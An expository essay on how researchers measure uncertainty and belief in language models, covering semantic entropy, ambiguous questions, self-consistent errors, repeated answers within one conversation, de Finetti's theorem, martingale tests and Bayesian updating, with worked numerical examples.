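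This makes it hard to detect ambiguity from the spread of answers. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy could separate ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones, using a small Llama model and the AmbigQA dataset. Semantic entropy scored an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance, while a classifier that used the model's hidden states scored 0.73. When a question was ambiguous, the error rate was about the same whether semantic entropy was low or high. Giving their error predictor information about ambiguity improved its performance, by more than 10 percentage points on some measures.

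Researchers often use TriviaQA as a set of questions with one right answer each, but a language model that checked the questions for missing details classified about 16% of them as ambiguous. This affects how we should read earlier results that used TriviaQA.

### Clarifying the question

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) introduced a way to separate ambiguity from other causes of variation. A language model first writes several clarified versions of the question, each resolving any ambiguity in one particular way. The model under test then answers each version many times. Ambiguity in the original question is probably the cause if the answers are consistent within each version but differ between versions, and probably isn't if they vary within a single version.

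The calculation pools the answers to all the clarified versions and divides their entropy into two parts:

entropy of pooled answers = average entropy within versions + spread between versions

Suppose the Cape Town question has five clarified versions. Three ask whether parliament sits there, and two ask whether the executive government does. A model that always answers correctly gives "yes" for the first three and "no" for the other two. Its pooled answers are split 60/40, so their entropy is 0.67. The entropy within each version is 0, so all of the variation comes from the ambiguity of the original question.

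"Did Anton Reicha die in Paris?" isn't ambiguous, so its clarified versions would only reword it. If the model answers each of them "yes" 60% of the time, the pooled entropy is again 0.67, but all of it lies within versions. A mixed case is also possible. If the model says "yes" 90% of the time when asked about parliament and 15% of the time when asked about the executive, its pooled answers are still split 60/40:

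| Question | Pooled entropy | Within versions | Between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Town, model knows the facts | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Cape Town, model is unsure of the facts | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Reicha | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

The method works less well for questions with several right answers. "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" is already clear, so no clarification would stop a well-informed model from varying its answers. The entropy within versions would remain at 1.10, and treating that as a measure of ignorance would be a mistake.

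Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, point out two further problems. A model that knows nothing about one interpretation may reuse its answer to another. If it says "yes" to all five versions of the Cape Town question, the spread between versions is 0, although the original question is still ambiguous. A model that is sensitive to wording can produce the opposite mistake. If it says "yes" to one version of the Reicha question 80% of the time and to another 40% of the time, the pooled share is 60% and the calculation gives a spread of 0.09 between versions, although both mean the same thing.

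One proposed method for detecting ambiguity doesn't use the answers. It generates clarified versions of the request, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups. The tests covered ordinary questions, questions about images, and requests for database queries, and used three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method's average AUROC was 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best method that used answers.

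That is a small improvement, and neither score is high. Their argument has stronger support from an experiment that kept the clarified versions fixed and changed only the model that answered them. Switching to a smaller model lowered the AUROC on AmbigQA by up to 0.042. The questions were equally ambiguous, so the estimates must have depended partly on the answering model's knowledge. Their method avoids this problem, but it will still miss any interpretation that the model writing the clarifications doesn't generate.

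### Two labels with several meanings

Papers on this subject usually divide the variation into "epistemic" and "aleatoric" parts, but they apply these labels differently. In the standard formula for several models, differences between models count as epistemic. The clarification method uses a formula of the same form with the labels reversed. For example, *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) calls variation between clarified questions aleatoric and variation within a clarified question epistemic.

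The labels are reversed because the formulas compare different things. The standard formula compares different models' answers to the same question, so disagreement shows how much the answer depends on what each model learned. The clarification method gives one model several versions of the question, and differences between its answers show how much the answer depends on what the question means. The 2023 paper that introduced the method acknowledges that its use of "epistemic" differs from the traditional definition.

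Researchers also disagree about what counts as aleatoric. Azizi includes ambiguity that a follow-up question could remove, such as which capital of South Africa someone means. Tomov and colleagues reserve the term for variation that would remain after any clarification. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that two categories are too few to cover everything researchers want to measure. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* says that popular definitions of the two terms directly contradict each other. So when a paper reports that a model's uncertainty is mostly epistemic, we need to check what the researchers varied and kept fixed before concluding that the model lacks knowledge.

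### Errors that a model repeats

Agreement between answers can mislead too. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied "self-consistent errors" in *Too Consistent to Detect*. When a model's greedy answer to a question was wrong, they sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and as inconsistent otherwise.

This test doesn't require the model to be completely certain. Suppose a model at temperature 1 gives a wrong answer 80% of the time and the right answer 20% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's share rises to 94%, and the chance that all 15 samples repeat it is about 40%. If the wrong answer's share at temperature 1 is 95% instead, the chance that all 15 samples repeat it at temperature 0.5 is about 96%. Some self-consistent errors would therefore look less unanimous at a higher temperature.

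Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the total. For example, suppose a small model is wrong on 30% of questions and a large one on 15%, and each makes self-consistent errors on 10%. Self-consistent errors are then a third of the small model's errors and two-thirds of the large model's. A method that looks for disagreement between answers would catch a smaller proportion of the large model's errors.

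They then tested four ways of detecting errors on four models. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across the models and the two sets of questions:

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
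| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition. If every sample gives the same wrong answer, the estimated entropy is 0, and no correct answer can have a lower entropy than that. The other three results are more informative, because those methods don't depend on disagreement between samples. The classifier did best, but it too found self-consistent errors harder to distinguish from correct answers. (These figures are for a classifier trained on one set of questions and tested on the other, which makes it less likely that it had just learned the quirks of one dataset.)

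Different models often make different self-consistent errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made one, only 9.6% led the much larger Llama 3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues used this to improve detection. They gave the question and the first model's answer to a second model, trained another classifier on the second model's hidden states, and combined the two scores:

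combined score = (1 − λ) × first model's score + λ × second model's score

They chose the λ that worked best on separate validation questions. The combination raised the range for self-consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. In a test on answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, even a 3-billion-parameter second model helped a little. With a 72-billion-parameter second model, the best λ was 1, so the combined score ignored the first model. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using a model that has learned more. A second model also can't be relied on to correct a misconception that both models learned from the same kind of text.

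Methods that return several possible answers have a similar weakness. Azizi builds sets of answers from a model's samples, aiming to include the right answer at a chosen rate. But if the right answer never appears in the samples, no threshold can put it in the set.

### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

A model that repeats the same wrong answer may not believe it. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found such cases in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They selected questions that a model answered correctly every time, under both greedy decoding and sampling, and then asked them again in a different setting. In one version, a child asked for help with a school project. In another, a student called Bob was taking a general knowledge test with Alice, who was described as the smarter of the two.

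The models got some of these questions wrong in the new setting. The researchers measured the models' certainty in those wrong answers using the probability of the first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers had certainty above the threshold.

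An answer can count as "certain" even when its probability is fairly low. For the base version of Mistral 7B in the school project setting, the threshold was a first-token probability of only 0.5, and about 20% of the errors exceeded it. At that probability, repeated sampling would often produce a different answer. The post-trained version gives stronger evidence, because about 20% of its errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

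The confident errors also fell on the same questions in both settings more often than expected by chance. For the base Mistral model on TriviaQA, 28% of the questions that produced confident errors in at least one setting did so in both. For randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size, the overlap was about 5%.

In the Bob setting, a model might also give a wrong answer because it is playing the part of Bob, since the prompt says that he is the weaker student and only needs to pass. That doesn't explain the errors in the school project setting, where the child only asks for help.

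Simhi and colleagues' results show that a steady wrong answer to one prompt may not reflect a firm false belief, because the same model may give the right answer just as steadily when someone asks the question plainly. They changed the prompt between the two stages, so their results don't show a model contradicting itself in repeated answers to one prompt.

### What a split or a unanimous answer shows

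If a question is clear and has only one right answer, but a model gives different answers to it, some of them must be wrong. If a model answers 60% of the time that Reicha died in Paris and 40% of the time that he didn't, at least 40% of its answers are false, whichever answer is right. So the model doesn't reliably give the right answer to this prompt. We can't conclude even that much from differing answers if the question is ambiguous or has several right answers.

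Unanimous answers can all be wrong. Tomov and colleagues prove that when each question has one right answer, low entropy usually goes with being close to the truth, but only for a model that does well on average and is often confident. How far to trust a unanimous answer therefore depends on how often the model's unanimous answers to similar questions have been right.

Suppose a model answers in every sample that Reicha died in Vienna. These answers are consistent but false, and the model may firmly believe them. More samples can't reveal the error, so we need another source, such as a biography of Reicha. To find out whether the model believes the answer, we need to ask it other questions whose answers depend on where he died.

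## Is it one uncertain belief or a mixture of confident ones?

A 60/40 split on the Reicha question could come from one credence of 0.6, or from a mixture of speakers who are each certain, 60% of them that the answer is "yes" and 40% that it is "no". In both cases we would expect about 60 "yes" answers in 100 conversations and about 600,000 in a million, so we can't tell them apart by counting single answers. Both are also consistent with every run starting from the same state.

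The two readings differ in what should happen when someone asks again in the same conversation. If the model is voicing a confident speaker, that speaker should still be sure of the answer.

### One model, many characters

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain where such speakers might come from. A base model learns to continue text written by an enormous number of people, including novelists who invented characters. When it continues a conversation, it produces what a character who fits the conversation so far might write, and many characters usually fit. On their account, the model maintains a distribution over all the characters consistent with the text, rather than choosing one at the start as an actor would. They call this distribution a superposition, and each new piece of text narrows it.

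They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chat model to think of an object, then tries to guess it with yes/no questions. A person would pick an object and stick to it, but the model, they say, picks nothing and only makes each answer consistent with the earlier ones. Suppose the answers so far would fit a key, a coin or a spoon. The user gives up and asks what the object was, and the model says "a key". If the user regenerates that reply, the model may say "a coin" instead.

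On the mixture reading, the speaker in the Reicha case is like the object in this game. No speaker has been selected before the first answer, and answering "yes" rules out every speaker who is sure the answer is "no".

The regeneration test can show that a model has no fixed secret, but not that it has one. A model that says "a key" every time may just have a habit of naming keys. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) describes a stricter test, which copies the conversation partway through and continues each copy differently. In one copy the tester asks the model to reveal its secret. In each of the others she asks whether the secret is a particular candidate that fits everything said so far. A model with a fixed secret should say "yes" to the candidate it revealed and "no" to the rest. The paper also argues that an agent whose only memory is the visible conversation can't keep to a fixed secret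 when that conversation leaves several candidates possible. Shanahan and colleagues point out that this is easy to fix by letting the model write the object down where the user can't see it. Models that reason privately before they reply can do this, so the argument from twenty questions applies best to models that answer immediately.

### Asking twice in one conversation

The natural test is therefore to ask the Reicha question, let the model answer, and ask it again in the same conversation. Suppose first that the model has a credence of 0.6, draws each answer from it, and takes no account of what it said before. Both answers will be "yes" in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of conversations. If the model is voicing one of two speakers who are completely sure, the second answer always matches the first:

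| First and second answer | One credence of 0.6 | Two certain speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 36% | 60% |
| Yes, no | 24% | 0% |
| No, yes | 24% | 0% |
| No, no | 16% | 40% |

In both columns the first answer is "yes" 60% of the time, and so is the second. Only the pairs differ.

Mutual information measures how much one answer tells us about the other:

I = Σ p(a, b) ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

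Here a and b are the two answers, and the sum runs over the four rows of the table. With independent answers, every fraction is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so I is 0. With two certain speakers,

I = 0.6 ln(0.6 / 0.36) + 0.4 ln(0.4 / 0.16) ≈ 0.67 nats

This is the whole entropy of a single answer, because the first answer determines the second. *A Conditional Mutual Information Analysis of Response Variety in Language Models* (2026) uses the same quantity to classify how a model's responses to one prompt are related. Its limiting cases include independence and complete dependence.

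A researcher who can see the model's probabilities can test this without running many conversations. The model computes its second answer from the text of the conversation, so she can write in "yes" as its first answer, read off the probability that its second answer is "yes", and then repeat this with "no" as the first answer. That probability should be 60% both times if the model has a single credence of 60%, but 100% after "yes" and 0% after "no" if it voices speakers who are each certain of their answer.

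Real speakers may not be certain, which makes the test much harder. Suppose half of the speakers would say "yes" 80% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. The overall share is again 60%, but both answers are "yes" in 40% of conversations, each of the other three pairs occurs in 20%, and the mutual information is only 0.014 nats. In 100 conversations we would expect 40 mixed pairs, compared with 48 if the answers were independent. The standard error is about 5, so we would need several hundred conversations to detect the difference reliably.

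### Models that repeat themselves

A more serious problem is that a model may repeat its first answer for reasons unrelated to confidence. Language models are good at continuing patterns, including a "yes" earlier in the conversation. People also tend to stand by what they have just said. Someone with a credence of 0.6 who answered "yes" a minute ago will usually answer "yes" again without having become any surer. So we would also expect the 60/0/0/40 result from an unsure model that tends to repeat its answers.

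Models can also do the opposite and even out their answers when they can see their earlier ones. *B-score* (2025) reports that a model asked for a random digit in separate conversations favours one digit, but when it can see its earlier choices, it balances them until each digit has appeared about 10% of the time. The effect depends on the question. When asked to pick randomly between Trump and Biden, GPT-4o chose each about half the time once it could see its earlier answers, but when asked for its preference, it kept choosing Biden. It also kept answering easy factual questions correctly, while its answers to hard ones varied.

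Mutual information doesn't distinguish a model that repeats its first answer from one that switches. If a model always contradicts its first answer, giving "yes, no" in 60% of conversations and "no, yes" in 40%, the mutual information is again 0.67 nats. It is safer to check how often each of the four answer pairs occurs.

Several changes to the design make repetition less of a problem:

- Reverse the second question. After "yes" to "Did Reicha die in Paris?", a model that copies words will say "yes" to "Did Reicha die somewhere other than Paris?", while a speaker who is sure of Paris will say "no". This exposes copying, but an unsure model that wants to be consistent will also say "no".
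- Run a control with a question that nobody could answer, such as where an invented composer died. If the model repeats itself just as often there, the repetition is probably a habit.
- Ask three times and look at the order. Suppose a model says "yes" 80% of the time after a "yes" and 30% of the time after a "no". It will answer "yes, yes, no" in 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 9.6% of conversations, but "yes, no, yes" in only 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 3.6%. If the model were voicing speakers who each say "yes" at some fixed rate, these two sequences would be equally common, because both contain two "yes" answers and one "no".
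- Measure how unsure the model is beforehand. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) does this in a study of models that give in to a user's pressure. It first samples independent answers to each question at temperature 1 and calculates their entropy. Only then does it apply the pressure, so that it can separate models that yield in order to please from models that yield because they were unsure.

### When leaning on an earlier answer shows ignorance

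Yadkori and colleagues (2024) used this dependence to measure a model's ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), which adapts their method to computer programs, describes the steps. The researcher samples an answer, adds it to the prompt and samples more. She then groups the answers by meaning and uses the model's probabilities to estimate the mutual information between them. She takes a high value as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. A value of zero means there is little, even if the answers vary.

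This partly solves a problem that semantic entropy can't. A model that knows all the right answers to the fire triangle question may vary its answers, but seeing "fuel" in the prompt gives it no new information, so its probabilities shouldn't change. A model that doesn't know where Reicha died has reason to raise the probability of "Paris" when the prompt contains it, since whoever wrote the prompt may have known the answer.

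*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) shows when this reasoning is exact. It compares two reasons to be 50% confident that a coin will land heads. Either the coin is known to be fair, or it is known to be biased but the direction is unknown. If the biased coin lands on its favored side 90% of the time, the probability of two heads in two tosses is (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 41%, compared with 25% for the fair coin. A model should therefore change its forecast after seeing one toss of the biased coin, but not of the fair coin.

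They propose training a model on pairs of answers that two experts gave independently to the same question. The model predicts the second answer after "cheating" by looking at the first, and how much it cheats shows how much it doesn't know. For an answer y, they calculate

V(y) = p(y) × [p(y again | y) − p(y)]

If the probability of "yes" stays at 60% after one "yes", V is 0. If it rises to 100%, V is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. They prove that if a model is calibrated on pairs, V is the variance of the true answer probability around the model's estimate, across the inputs the model can't tell apart.

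Ordinary chat models have not had this training, and the first answer in a chat comes from the model itself, not from another expert. If a model with a credence of 0.6 recognises "yes" as its own guess, it has learned nothing about Reicha and has no reason to change its credence. Its mutual information would be zero even though it doesn't know the answer. So a zero is good evidence of knowledge only if the model would have treated the earlier answer as coming from someone who might know.

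In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether models are selective about copying answers from the prompt. They first trained a small model on artificial questions, some with a fixed answer and some whose answer changed at random each time. When the prompt included an answer, the model adopted it for questions with fixed answers, even if it was wrong, and ignored it for the random ones. This shows that a network can learn to copy an answer only when the question has a fixed one.

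They then tried real text, picking places where a small LLaMA model was uncertain about the next token and using a much larger model to decide whether the token was knowable. They gave the small model the passage with one of its own guesses filled in, followed by the same passage without the guess. If the small model became much more certain of the next token with a guess in its prompt, they predicted that the token was knowable. This worked moderately well when each copy of the passage began with a start-of-document marker, with an AUROC of 0.68. Without the marker, the AUROC fell to 0.56, no better than using the small model's original entropy. On Pythia, another model family, the method scored only 0.53 to 0.54 even with the marker.

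The marker also matters for the mixture reading because it signals that a new text has begun, probably by a different author. If repeated answers come from a confident speaker who persists through the conversation, a new document should bring a new speaker, and the second answer should be "yes" about 60% of the time whatever the first one was. If the second answer still tends to match the first, the model may be treating the first as evidence about Reicha. It may also just be copying the first answer across the marker, so this comparison needs the control question too.

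### What de Finetti's theorem leaves undecided

Suppose a careful experiment removes every trace of copying, and the pairs still come out at 60/0/0/40. The model could be voicing a mixture of confident speakers, but a single unsure believer could give exactly the same answers. Say she has a credence of 0.6 that Reicha died in Paris, and someone asks her to predict the answer a reliable reference book will give each time he opens it. Before he first opens it, she gives "yes" a probability of 60%. Once he has read out one "yes", she is certain that every later reading will be "yes". A model with one such uncertain belief, writing what the book would contain, will produce "yes, yes" 60% of the time and "no, no" 40% of the time.

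A theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti shows that this isn't a peculiarity of the example. It concerns exchangeable sequences, meaning sequences whose probability stays the same when the answers are put in a different order. For yes/no answers, the theorem says that any infinite exchangeable sequence has the form

P(k "yes" and n − k "no", in a given order) = ∫ r^k (1 − r)^(n − k) dμ(r)

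Here r is a rate of saying "yes" and μ is a probability distribution over rates. The sequence looks as if someone drew a rate from μ at the start, then produced each answer independently at that rate. If μ puts all its weight on r = 0.6, we get the independent answers, with pairs of 36/24/24/16. If it puts 60% of its weight on r = 1 and 40% on r = 0, we get 60/0/0/40.

The theorem leaves open what μ stands for. It could give the proportions of different speakers that the model might voice, or one Bayesian's credences about an unknown rate, which she updates after each answer. The two descriptions assign the same probability to every sequence of answers, so asking a thousand times instead of twice would not distinguish them.

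Even copying can fit the formula. Suppose an urn holds six balls marked "yes" and four marked "no", and we repeatedly draw a ball at random and return it with another of the same kind. Each answer then makes itself more likely in future. The chance of "yes, yes" is 6/10 × 7/11, or 38%. The sequences "yes, yes, no" and "yes, no, yes" both have a probability of 12.7%, so the test of order does not detect the copying. Every sequence of answers has the same probability as it would under a mixture of speakers whose rates of "yes" follow a bell-shaped distribution around 0.6 (the beta distribution with parameters 6 and 4), or for a Bayesian who starts with that distribution as her prior, even though the urn contains no speakers and has no beliefs.

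Statisticians have long debated whether the hidden rate is real. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) explains that the rate is a function of the infinite sequence of answers, so someone who had seen all the answers would already know it. According to *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024), de Finetti meant exchangeability to describe what an agent knows about a sequence, not a physical property of the sequence. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) applies this view to language models, treating a model's next-token probabilities as the predictions of a Bayesian inferring the process behind the text.

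Repeated answers to one prompt can therefore show how spread out μ is and whether the order of the answers matters, but not whether μ describes speakers, credences or a habit of repetition. Changing the prompt might help settle that, because descriptions that predict the same answers to one prompt can predict different answers to another. Telling the model that a careful musicologist is speaking should change its answers a lot if it is uncertain about who is speaking. Telling it that Reicha taught at the Paris Conservatoire, which he did, should have more effect if it is uncertain about Reicha. Neither result would be decisive, since a speaker's identity and the facts are connected in most texts, but they could favour one description over the others.

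### Does a model change its mind just by answering?

De Finetti's theorem applies to a language model only if the answers that it produces in one context are in fact exchangeable, as *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) notes. A weaker condition, which every exchangeable sequence meets, is that the model's probabilities form a martingale. Let q_n be the probability of "yes" for the next answer after n answers. The condition is

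E[q_(n+1) | first n answers] = q_n

So a model that now gives "yes" a probability of 60% may move up or down after its next answer, but the possible moves must average out. The answers came from the model and contain no news about the world, so there is nothing in them to push its probabilities in a predictable direction. We can check this for the first step of the Reicha case, where "yes" comes up 60% of the time:

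| Effect of the first answer | Probability of "yes" after "yes" | After "no" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one credence of 0.6) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Reveals a certain speaker | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Adds a ball to the urn | 64% | 55% | 60% |
| Makes the model even out its answers | 50% | 70% | 58% |
| Makes the model switch | 0% | 100% | 40% |

The first three rows all meet the condition, so the martingale test can't distinguish one uncertain belief from a mixture of confident ones. It shows whether a model is coherent enough for either description to fit.

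Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used the condition to test the popular idea that language models learn from their prompts by Bayesian inference. They also make this section's opening point, that sequences of predictions, unlike single predictions, can identify the distribution over rates. In their example, a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a model to fill in the rest. If the condition fails, the model's forecast for a patient can depend on how many other patients' results it has already made up. They call this "introspective hallucination", because the model's predictions change in response to its own output.

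In their simplest experiment, Falck and colleagues gave models 50 random zeros and ones, drawn with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of a one, and had them continue the sequence. Over 25 numbers, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, although GPT-4 often did not. Over 100 numbers, violations were more common. The researchers expected some trouble with long sequences, since a model with a 1% chance of departing from Bayesian behavior at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. But all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed a test with continuous numbers, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 departed from the Bayesian benchmark on a made-up medical task with symptoms and diagnoses. The researchers concluded that this kind of learning isn't Bayesian.

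All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and continuing a list of random numbers is an unusual task. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the test on ordinary multiple-choice questions instead. They instructed Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same question repeatedly in one context, with one answer per line. Because there were only a few possible answers, the researchers could read the model's exact probabilities at each step. They averaged these probabilities over many separate runs and plotted how the average changed from step to step.

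On a common-sense question, the average drifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers, which violates the martingale condition, and then stabilized. Kim and colleagues suggest that the earlier answers act as a summary of the model's own uncertainty. Identical answers indicate that the model is fairly sure, and varied answers indicate that several options are open. With only one or two answers, the summary contains too little information to stabilize the probabilities.

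They removed most of the early drift with "seed answers". They asked the question in the ordinary way in separate conversations, collected five answers, and put these in the prompt before the model began its own list. For the Reicha question, the prompt might already contain three "yes" and two "no" answers.

A list of seeds that includes both "yes" and "no" rules out a speaker who is certain of either answer, because that speaker would not have given the other one. If the model then says "yes" 60% of the time, it may be reporting its own uncertainty, or it may be continuing a list that is 60% "yes". We therefore learn little from the result about what the model was doing before it saw the seeds.

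Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a steady average doesn't prove that the martingale condition holds. The model that says "yes" 80% of the time after a "yes" and 30% of the time after a "no" is an example. Averaged over all runs, its probability of "yes" is exactly 60% at every step. But after a "yes", the probability is 80% for the next answer, 70% for the one after that, and 65% for the third, so it drifts predictably back towards 60%. After a "no", the probability drifts predictably upwards, and the two drifts cancel out in the average.

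For this reason, Kim and colleagues also compared the model's prediction for its next answer with its predictions for later ones, all made from the same history. Seed answers also reduced the mismatch between these predictions, as did further training that pushed the model's early predictions towards its later ones. Combining the two worked best. But if a model passes this test after being trained to pass it, that doesn't show that it had a coherent belief beforehand.

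Kim and colleagues describe the distribution that a model settles into as its true belief. Their accuracy results make this doubtful, at least without seeds, because they show that a stable distribution can be a poor guide to what the model would otherwise have said. On the common-sense questions, the model was right 78% of the time when asked directly. When they took its answer from the repeated lists, accuracy fell to 50% without seeds and returned to 78% with five. The instruction to answer repeatedly seems to have changed the model's answers, perhaps because it included a sample list with mixed letters to show the format, although Kim and colleagues say that the models used the sample only for the layout.

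### Who holds the belief?

Whether the model contradicts itself depends partly on whose belief we are discussing. If one character in a novel is sure that Reicha died in Paris and another is sure that he died in Vienna, neither the characters nor the novelist have contradicted themselves.

Shanahan and colleagues apply this thinking to language models. They hold that the simulator, which they define as the base model together with the sampling process and the user interface, has no beliefs of its own. A character can appear to have beliefs, to the extent that the model plays it convincingly. In their example, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup tells a user that France are the champions. On their view, the model is playing a helpful and well-informed person of 2018 who would have believed this, and doesn't literally believe it itself.

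If that is right, the norm against believing both p and not-p applies at most to each character separately. Two runs that produce different characters can then give contradictory answers without violating the norm, and 0.6 is the chance of getting one sort of character, not anyone's credence.

One objection is that the simulator's 60% must come from information about where composers died, and it uses the same information whichever character is speaking. If having that information is enough for belief, the model has beliefs too, not only the characters. Shanahan and colleagues also limit their account to base models. They say that it is unclear whether the account holds for models trained further with human feedback, and that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down in those models. Developers train chat models to play one character, the assistant, in nearly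 every conversation, so it matters much less whether we attribute a belief to the model or to the character.

The conversation is a third candidate. Smolin and Wilder's distinction between the weights and an instance allows a belief to form partway through a conversation. An instance might be unsure about Reicha before its first answer. Once it has written "yes", its text includes a claim that he died in Paris, and it may treat the matter as settled. If it later says "no" in the same conversation, the same instance has given incompatible answers, which isn't the case when two separate conversations disagree. Even then, it may have dropped the first view before adopting the second, as people do when they change their minds.

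These levels can also fit together, with one uncertain belief in the model producing a mixture of characters who hold confident ones. Suppose that the weights encode a credence of 0.6 that Reicha died in Paris, and that training has taught the model to write as a knowledgeable assistant. Such an assistant would know where Reicha died, so it would answer "yes" with complete confidence if he died in Paris and "no" with complete confidence if he didn't. The model should therefore assign a probability of 0.6 to a confident "yes" and 0.4 to a confident "no", and sampling from those probabilities produces the first answer in 60% of conversations and the second in 40%.

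## Does the model report and act on a single degree of belief?

If a model has a credence of 0.6 that Reicha died in Paris, that credence should also affect its answers to related questions, its stated confidence and its bets.

### Asking whether the opposite is true

The simplest check is to ask the model "Is it true that Reicha died in Paris?" and "Is it false that Reicha died in Paris?" in separate conversations, many times each. Answering "yes" to the first question 60% of the time and to the second 40% of the time fits a single credence of 0.6, but answering "yes" to both 60% of the time doesn't fit any single credence.

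But a habit of saying "yes" could also produce the second result. Suppose the model's credence gives odds of O in favour of Paris, and its habit multiplies the odds of "yes" by B whatever the question is. Then

odds of "yes" to the first question = B × O

odds of "yes" to the second question = B / O

Dividing the first line by the second gives O², and multiplying them gives B², so we can work out both numbers from the two shares:

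| "Yes" to "Is it true?" | "Yes" to "Is it false?" | Credence after removing the habit | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.50 | 1.5 |

Although the shares in the second and fourth rows both add up to 120%, a model that says "yes" 70% and 50% of the time seems to have some information about Reicha in addition to its habit of saying "yes". When the shares are 60% and 60%, correcting for that habit leaves even odds, which we would also expect from a model that is guessing.

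This correction can explain away too much, because any two shares fit some combination of O and B. The habit needs to be measured separately, for example with questions about invented composers. If the model answers "yes" to about 60% of those, B is about 1.5 and the correction is reasonable, as long as the habit is equally strong for real composers.

Passing the check is only weak evidence that the model has a single credence, because a mixture of confident speakers would also pass and the check covers only one proposition and its negation. Asked whether Reicha died in a given city, a model might say "yes" 60% of the time for Paris, 45% for Vienna and 40% for Prague, and still pass the check for each city. He died in at most one of them, so coherent credences couldn't add up to more than 1, but these rates add up to 1.45.

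### Updating on new evidence

The rules of probability also determine how a credence should change given new evidence. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven models follow Bayes' rule in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*. They took 767 patient records and randomly split each patient's measurements into two parts. They showed a model the first part, asked whether the patient had diabetes, and used the probability of a "true" answer as the model's prior. Then they revealed the remaining measurements and asked again.

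They also asked how likely the new measurements would be for a patient with diabetes and for one without. Bayes' rule says that

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | diabetes) / P(evidence | no diabetes)

If a model initially assigns a 30% probability to a patient having diabetes, and estimates that the new measurements are four times as likely in a patient with diabetes as in one without, its odds should rise from 3/7 to 12/7, a probability of about 63%.

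None of the models came close to following this rule. For Llama 3.1 8B, the mean squared difference between the model's new probability and the one Bayes' rule required was 0.06, a typical gap of about 24 percentage points. The other six models' values ranged from 0.11 to 0.25, and the typical gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash was about 50 points. Every model except GPT-4o gave probabilities that predicted the diagnosis less well after it saw all the measurements than after it saw only some of them.

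These failures might come partly from the way Pal and colleagues measured belief. Training on rewards can make a model's output probabilities much more extreme than its accuracy justifies. Suppose a model's credence correctly rises from 0.4 to 0.6, but training has sharpened its answers as much as a temperature of one-sixth would. Its probability of saying "true" then rises from 8% to 92%. Under Bayes' rule, the same evidence should raise 8% to only 16%, so the model appears to miss by about 75 points even though its credence changed correctly.

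The same distortion could explain why more information seemed to make predictions worse. The researchers scored predictions by squared error, which penalises overconfidence heavily. If the right figure is 60%, a model that moves from 50% to 92% has moved in the right direction, but its expected squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.34.

A model whose stated probabilities break the rules of probability may still have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder cite other work in which models' stated probabilities are incoherent, but they point out that people's are too. Turning a vague belief into a precise number is an imperfect process, and the number can depend on how someone asks for it.

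### Asking a model about its own answer

Another way to look for a credence is to have the model judge an answer it has already given. Researchers at Anthropic did this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They sampled an answer from a model, showed the model the question and the answer, and asked whether the answer was true or false. They called the probability the model gave to "true" P(True). If a model names Paris in 60% of its answers and Vienna in 40%, and these shares express its credences, then P(True) should be 0.6 for Paris and 0.4 for Vienna.

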